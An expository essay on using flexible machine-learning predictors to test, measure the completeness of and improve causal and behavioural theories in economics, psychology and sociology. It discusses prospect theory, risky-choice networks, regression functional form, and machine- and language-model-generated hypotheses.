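A flexible learner can help test a causal theory without estimating a causal effect. If a random forest predicts wages much better than a theory does from the same information, the theory is missing something, even if nobody can interpret the forest.

Shmueli considers such learners ill-suited to explanatory modelling, but lists six scientific uses for prediction. Researchers can use predictive models to generate new hypotheses, to develop and compare measures of a construct, and to find improvements to existing explanatory models. They can also check whether a theory is relevant to practice, compare rival theories by how well each predicts, and find out how predictable an outcome is. In Shmueli's view, the further a theory's predictive accuracy falls below that of the best available model, the more there may be left to learn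 about the phenomenon.

In 2017 the psychologists Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall argued that psychology would benefit from choosing prediction over explanation. As Del Giudice (2024) summarises their case in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, models built to explain behaviour tend to fit chance features of one sample and predict poorly in the next. Yarkoni and Westfall therefore wanted psychologists to worry less about elegant causal models, work on questions such as how to infer personality from people's use of online media, and judge success by accuracy on new cases.

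Del Giudice agrees that psychology could gain from more prediction, but warns against using a model built for prediction as an explanation without considering what was sacrificed to improve its predictions. For example, some psychologists describe mental disorders as networks of symptoms and estimate the links with a version of the lasso. The lasso sets weak links to zero, so it tends to return a network with few links even if the real one has many, especially in small samples. A variable can also predict well merely because researchers measured it precisely. If trust and usefulness were independent and affected intention equally, but usefulness was measured perfectly while half the variance in the trust scores was random error, the trust scores would explain only half as much of the variance in intention as the usefulness scores.

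The two sides are closer than Yarkoni and Westfall's slogan suggests. Yarkoni and Westfall acknowledged that a biased, psychologically implausible model can predict better than a more realistic one. So they were recommending a different goal, not claiming that the best predictor is the true theory.

### Completeness

A theory's prediction error is hard to judge by itself because some outcomes are hard for any model to predict. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, propose a measure called completeness:

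$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $E_{\text{naive}}$ is the error of a simple rule, such as guessing at random, and $E_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest error any model could achieve with the same variables. If the naive rule has an error of 1.0, the theory 0.6 and the best flexible learner 0.5, completeness is 0.4/0.5, or 80%.

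Two theories with the same error can differ in completeness. Suppose a guarantee and a discount are equally persuasive under a theory: nobody buys with neither, half of customers buy with one, and everybody buys with both. These predictions are exactly right in one shop, but in another, 10% of customers buy with only the guarantee and 90% with only the discount. If all four combinations are equally common, the theory's mean squared error is 0.125 in both shops. In the first shop no model could do better, so the theory is 100% complete. In the second, the best possible error is 0.045 and always predicting 50% has an error of 0.25, so the theory is only 61% complete.

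Fudenberg and colleagues estimated completeness for experiments in which many people faced the same problem. In one, 179 students stated the smallest sure payment they would accept instead of each of 50 lotteries. With so many answers per lottery, the average answer is close to the best possible prediction. The theories and results were:

| Task and theory | Naive error | Theory's error | Best error | Completeness |
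|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing lotteries: people misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains (prospect theory) | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| Imitating coin flips: people alternate too often | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |
| Playing an unfamiliar game: players differ in how many steps ahead they reason | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| The same theory, in games where one move is clearly best against a random opponent | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |

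These numbers are more relevant to causal theories than most measures of fit, because the researchers set the lotteries and games themselves. A rule that predicts how people's answers differ between lotteries therefore also predicts how changing a lottery would change the answers. Survey data lack this advantage. They also rarely contain many people with identical characteristics, so researchers have to use a flexible learner to estimate the best possible error. The result is an upper bound on completeness. If an undiscovered model could reach an error of 0.3 in the first example, the theory would be 57% complete rather than 80%.

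### Large and small gaps

A large gap in predictive accuracy between a theory and a flexible learner suggests the theory has the wrong form, but doesn't show what is wrong with it. A curve in the effect of skill and an interaction between skill and age could produce gaps of the same size. The gap also can't reveal a cause that nobody measured, because the learner has the same variables as the theory. In observational data, the structure the theory leaves out may not be causal. Suppose the young applicants who take a training course are mostly the motivated ones, while older applicants attend regardless of motivation. A forest will find a larger wage difference between trained and untrained people among the young, even if the course helps everyone equally.

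A small gap does not prove that the theory is right. A theory with its arrows reversed may predict just as well, as with trust and the intention to buy. The theory may also be so flexible that it would have fitted almost any data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang assess this flexibility with a measure they call restrictiveness. They generate random patterns of behaviour, fit the theory to each, and divide its average error by that of a simple baseline. A score of 0 means the theory can fit any pattern, and a score of 1 means it fits random patterns no better than the baseline.

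Liang (2025) reports in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that prospect theory scores only 0.28 for lotteries with two outcomes. Flexibility may therefore explain much of its 92% completeness. The theory rules out more when lotteries have more outcomes, so a good fit there would be better evidence. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) combines the two ideas in one score, which penalises a theory for all the badly fitting predictions it allows instead of judging only its best-fitting version.

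Completeness also depends on which variables the researcher has. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their answers to five lotteries, the lowest achievable error for the other lotteries was 55.45, compared with 65.58 in the main analysis. Prospect theory was nearly complete for predicting answers from the lottery alone, but it left out differences between people. Shmueli suggests that little remains to be learned once a theory approaches the benchmark, but this is true only for a given set of variables.

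Prediction in a new setting is a harder test of a causal theory, which should account for what happens when circumstances change. Liang describes a comparison in which flexible learners predicted risky choices better than economic models when trained and tested in the same setting, but worse when tested in a different one. The economic models had the advantage when the new setting involved different lotteries. But for either kind of model, accuracy in old settings doesn't guarantee accuracy in new ones. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that shoppers may react differently to a sales tax than to an equal price increase by a firm, and that researchers can't tell from data on firms' prices whether they do.

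### Relaxing a theory one assumption at a time

Researchers can find out which part of a theory is at fault by dropping its assumptions one by one. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues did this for risky choices in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). A commentary quoted by the NOMIS Foundation says this field has dozens of competing theories and little consensus. Peterson and colleagues collected people's decisions on 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest previous data set. Each problem was a choice between two gambles, such as a certain dollar or a 50% chance of two dollars.

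Many of the classic theories give each gamble a value of the form

$$V = \sum_i \pi(p_i)\,u(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a possible payoff, $p_i$ its probability, $u$ the payoff's worth to the person and $\pi$ the weight the person gives to the probability. Expected utility theory lets $u$ take any shape but fixes $\pi(p) = p$. Prospect theory lets both vary. Researchers usually choose a formula for each curve, but Peterson and colleagues had neural networks learn the curves from the data. They then tried less restricted networks. One could use any function of a gamble's payoffs and probabilities, as long as it valued each gamble separately. The least restricted could also let the value of one gamble depend on the other.

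Accuracy here is the share of problems for which a model correctly predicted which gamble most people chose:

| Model | What the networks could learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The curve $u$ | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | The curves $u$ and $\pi$ | 82.33% |
| Context-dependent | Any function of both gambles | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | Two versions of each curve, and when to use them | 84.15% |

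The network that valued each gamble separately predicted choices better than prospect theory but worse than the context-dependent network. The biggest improvement came from letting the value of each gamble depend on the other. Since the context-dependent class includes the simpler ones as special cases, this is evidence against the assumption, shared by expected utility and prospect theory, that people value each gamble separately. Averaging over people with different tastes could create a similar pattern, but Peterson and colleagues obtained similar results for individual participants.

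The improvement is modest on this measure of accuracy. The expected-utility model already achieves 90% of the gain over random guessing made by the best predictor, the context-dependent network. The ranking also depended on the amount of data. On samples as small as those in earlier research, theories by human researchers tended to beat the networks, and a later version of prospect theory beat the original. Both results reversed with more data. Given the trade-off between bias and variance, a theory may win on a few hundred problems simply because it has less to estimate.

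Peterson and colleagues wanted a model they could interpret, so they looked for the problems where the context-dependent network did much better than a classic theory. Many involved a gamble that was worse than the other in every outcome, or a choice between likely losses and high uncertainty. They then built the mixture of theories, which has two curves for payoffs, one of which gives losses more weight than gains, and two for probabilities, one of which gives small probabilities too much weight. Other networks take both gambles as input and set the mix of curves. The curves are easy to plot and resemble those of the classic theories, but the networks that mix them are not interpretable. A separate analysis found that the mix of payoff curves depended mainly on the largest and smallest payoffs and on how much the payoffs varied.

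### Checking and repairing a regression

Verhagen (2024), in *Incorporating Machine Learning into Sociological Model-Building*, proposes a similar check for ordinary regressions:

1. Fit the planned regression and a flexible learner to exactly the same variables.
2. Compare their errors on people left out of the fitting.
3. If the learner does much better, use a summary such as SHAP to see what the regression lacks, and add it.

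Using the same variables keeps the learner from gaining accuracy through mediators or common effects that the researcher had good reason to leave out. Verhagen also recommends combining many learners, because a researcher could make a poor regression look good by comparing it with a single badly tuned learner. Sociologists seldom check the functional form of their regressions. In 2022 the field's two leading American journals published 32 articles that relied on adjusting for observed variables, and none used the standard tests for a wrong functional form.

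Verhagen illustrates the danger with a simulated survey of 900 people. The question is whether having grandchildren makes people worry more about climate change. In the simulation, worry rises with age, and rises fastest between 65 and 75. The result depends on how the regression treats age:

| Effect of age in the regression | Coefficient of grandchildren | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −0.02 | 0.88 |
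| Quadratic curve | −0.68 | 0.89 |
| Line with bends, as in the simulation | 0.57 | 0.91 |

Grandparents are older than other people, so when the regression models the effect of age incorrectly, the coefficient for grandchildren reflects part of the error. The quadratic model fits slightly better than the straight line, but its coefficient for grandchildren is significant and has the wrong sign.

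The example also shows a weakness in the proposed check. With squared error and the average as the baseline, completeness is the ratio of the two $R^2$ values, so the straight-line model is about 97% complete and the quadratic model about 98%. A researcher who saw such small gaps might well decide that no repair was needed. Overall accuracy here depends mostly on age, but the hypothesis is about a variable that adds little to it. Double machine learning is more direct in such cases because it estimates the effect of grandchildren without the researcher having to find the right curve for age.

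### Machine-generated hypotheses

Researchers can also look for new hypotheses by studying what an algorithm predicts well. Liang and Drew Fudenberg examined games in which an algorithm correctly predicted people's moves and a standard theory did not. Players in these games seemed to avoid risk, which the theory did not account for. When Liang and Fudenberg added risk aversion to the theory, it predicted as well as the algorithm and continued to do well on new games.

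The pattern is harder to describe when the data are pictures. Liang gives the example of Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024), who studied American judges' decisions about whether to detain defendants before trial. They trained an algorithm to predict these decisions from mugshots, then used it to create artificial faces whose predicted chance of detention gradually increased. People who saw pairs of these faces described the differences. Their descriptions led to two hypotheses, that judges are more likely to release defendants who look well-groomed and that they are more likely to release defendants with heavy faces.

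The artificial faces show which features change the algorithm's prediction, but they don't establish that those features influence judges. Well-groomed defendants may be more likely to have a job or a good lawyer, and the judge may be responding to that. To test whether grooming itself matters, researchers could show people the same case file with different versions of the photograph.

Language models can now do some of the describing. In one method that Liang reviews, a sparse autoencoder finds features of texts that predict an outcome, and a language model names them. One such finding was that headlines about surprising things get more clicks. Liang considers such findings more intuitive than surprising. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained a language model to reason about the kind of gambles Peterson and colleagues had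 used. The model's explanations cited dozens of psychological mechanisms, including both risk-seeking and uncertainty aversion. Some cited delay discounting, a preference for earlier rewards, although the problems described only payoffs and probabilities. A model that can draw on so many mechanisms can find an explanation for almost any choice, so its explanations need the same scrutiny as a theory with low restrictiveness.

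Centaur, a more ambitious project, is a language model trained further on people's behaviour in psychological experiments. According to an abstract in the NOMIS Foundation's *The Computer Science of Human Decisions*, it captures behaviour across many domains, and the additional training made its internal activity more similar to human brain activity. Its developers hope it will guide new theories. Work on such models continues with *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026).

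*Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) objects that highly predictive models such as Centaur offer limited insight into how people think. The network that predicted orbits without Newton's law is a good reason to take this objection seriously. Liang raises another problem with using language models in place of human subjects. Nothing guarantees that a language model will behave like people in situations unlike its training data, whereas a theory's assumptions determine what it predicts for a new situation.

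*Automated scientific minimization of regret* uses predictive models to improve readable ones. The method focuses on cases that the predictive model gets right and the readable model gets wrong, since random noise cannot explain those errors. In a task where people chose between options with several attributes, it found readable models that predicted choices about as well as people's inconsistency allowed. That makes Centaur and similar predictive models more useful as benchmarks for theories than as theories themselves.

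### Testing on new data

A hypothesis found by searching through data, like an interaction found by a causal forest, needs a test on other data, because a long search will turn up some patterns by chance. Researchers can set aside part of the original data for this test, as long as they don't keep revising the hypothesis after looking at the results. Verhagen's repairs need the same kind of test, since adding a curve after seeing the data can change the coefficient of interest.

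Language models make independence harder to guarantee because their training text may include descriptions of the data. Liang discusses an experiment that used language models to generate instrumental variables for estimating the effect of schooling on earnings. The results included well-known instruments, such as distance to the nearest college, and some new ones, such as crime on campus. The well-known ones could have come from the training text, so Liang thinks problems nobody has studied before would be a better test.

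Testing on new data guards against chance findings but not against confounding, so a causal hypothesis also needs an experiment, or at least a design that deals with the confounders. Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan had an algorithm search for choices that expected utility theory could not explain. Liang reports that the algorithm rediscovered known violations and found some that nobody had documented. The researchers then offered these choices to human subjects, whose decisions violated the theory.
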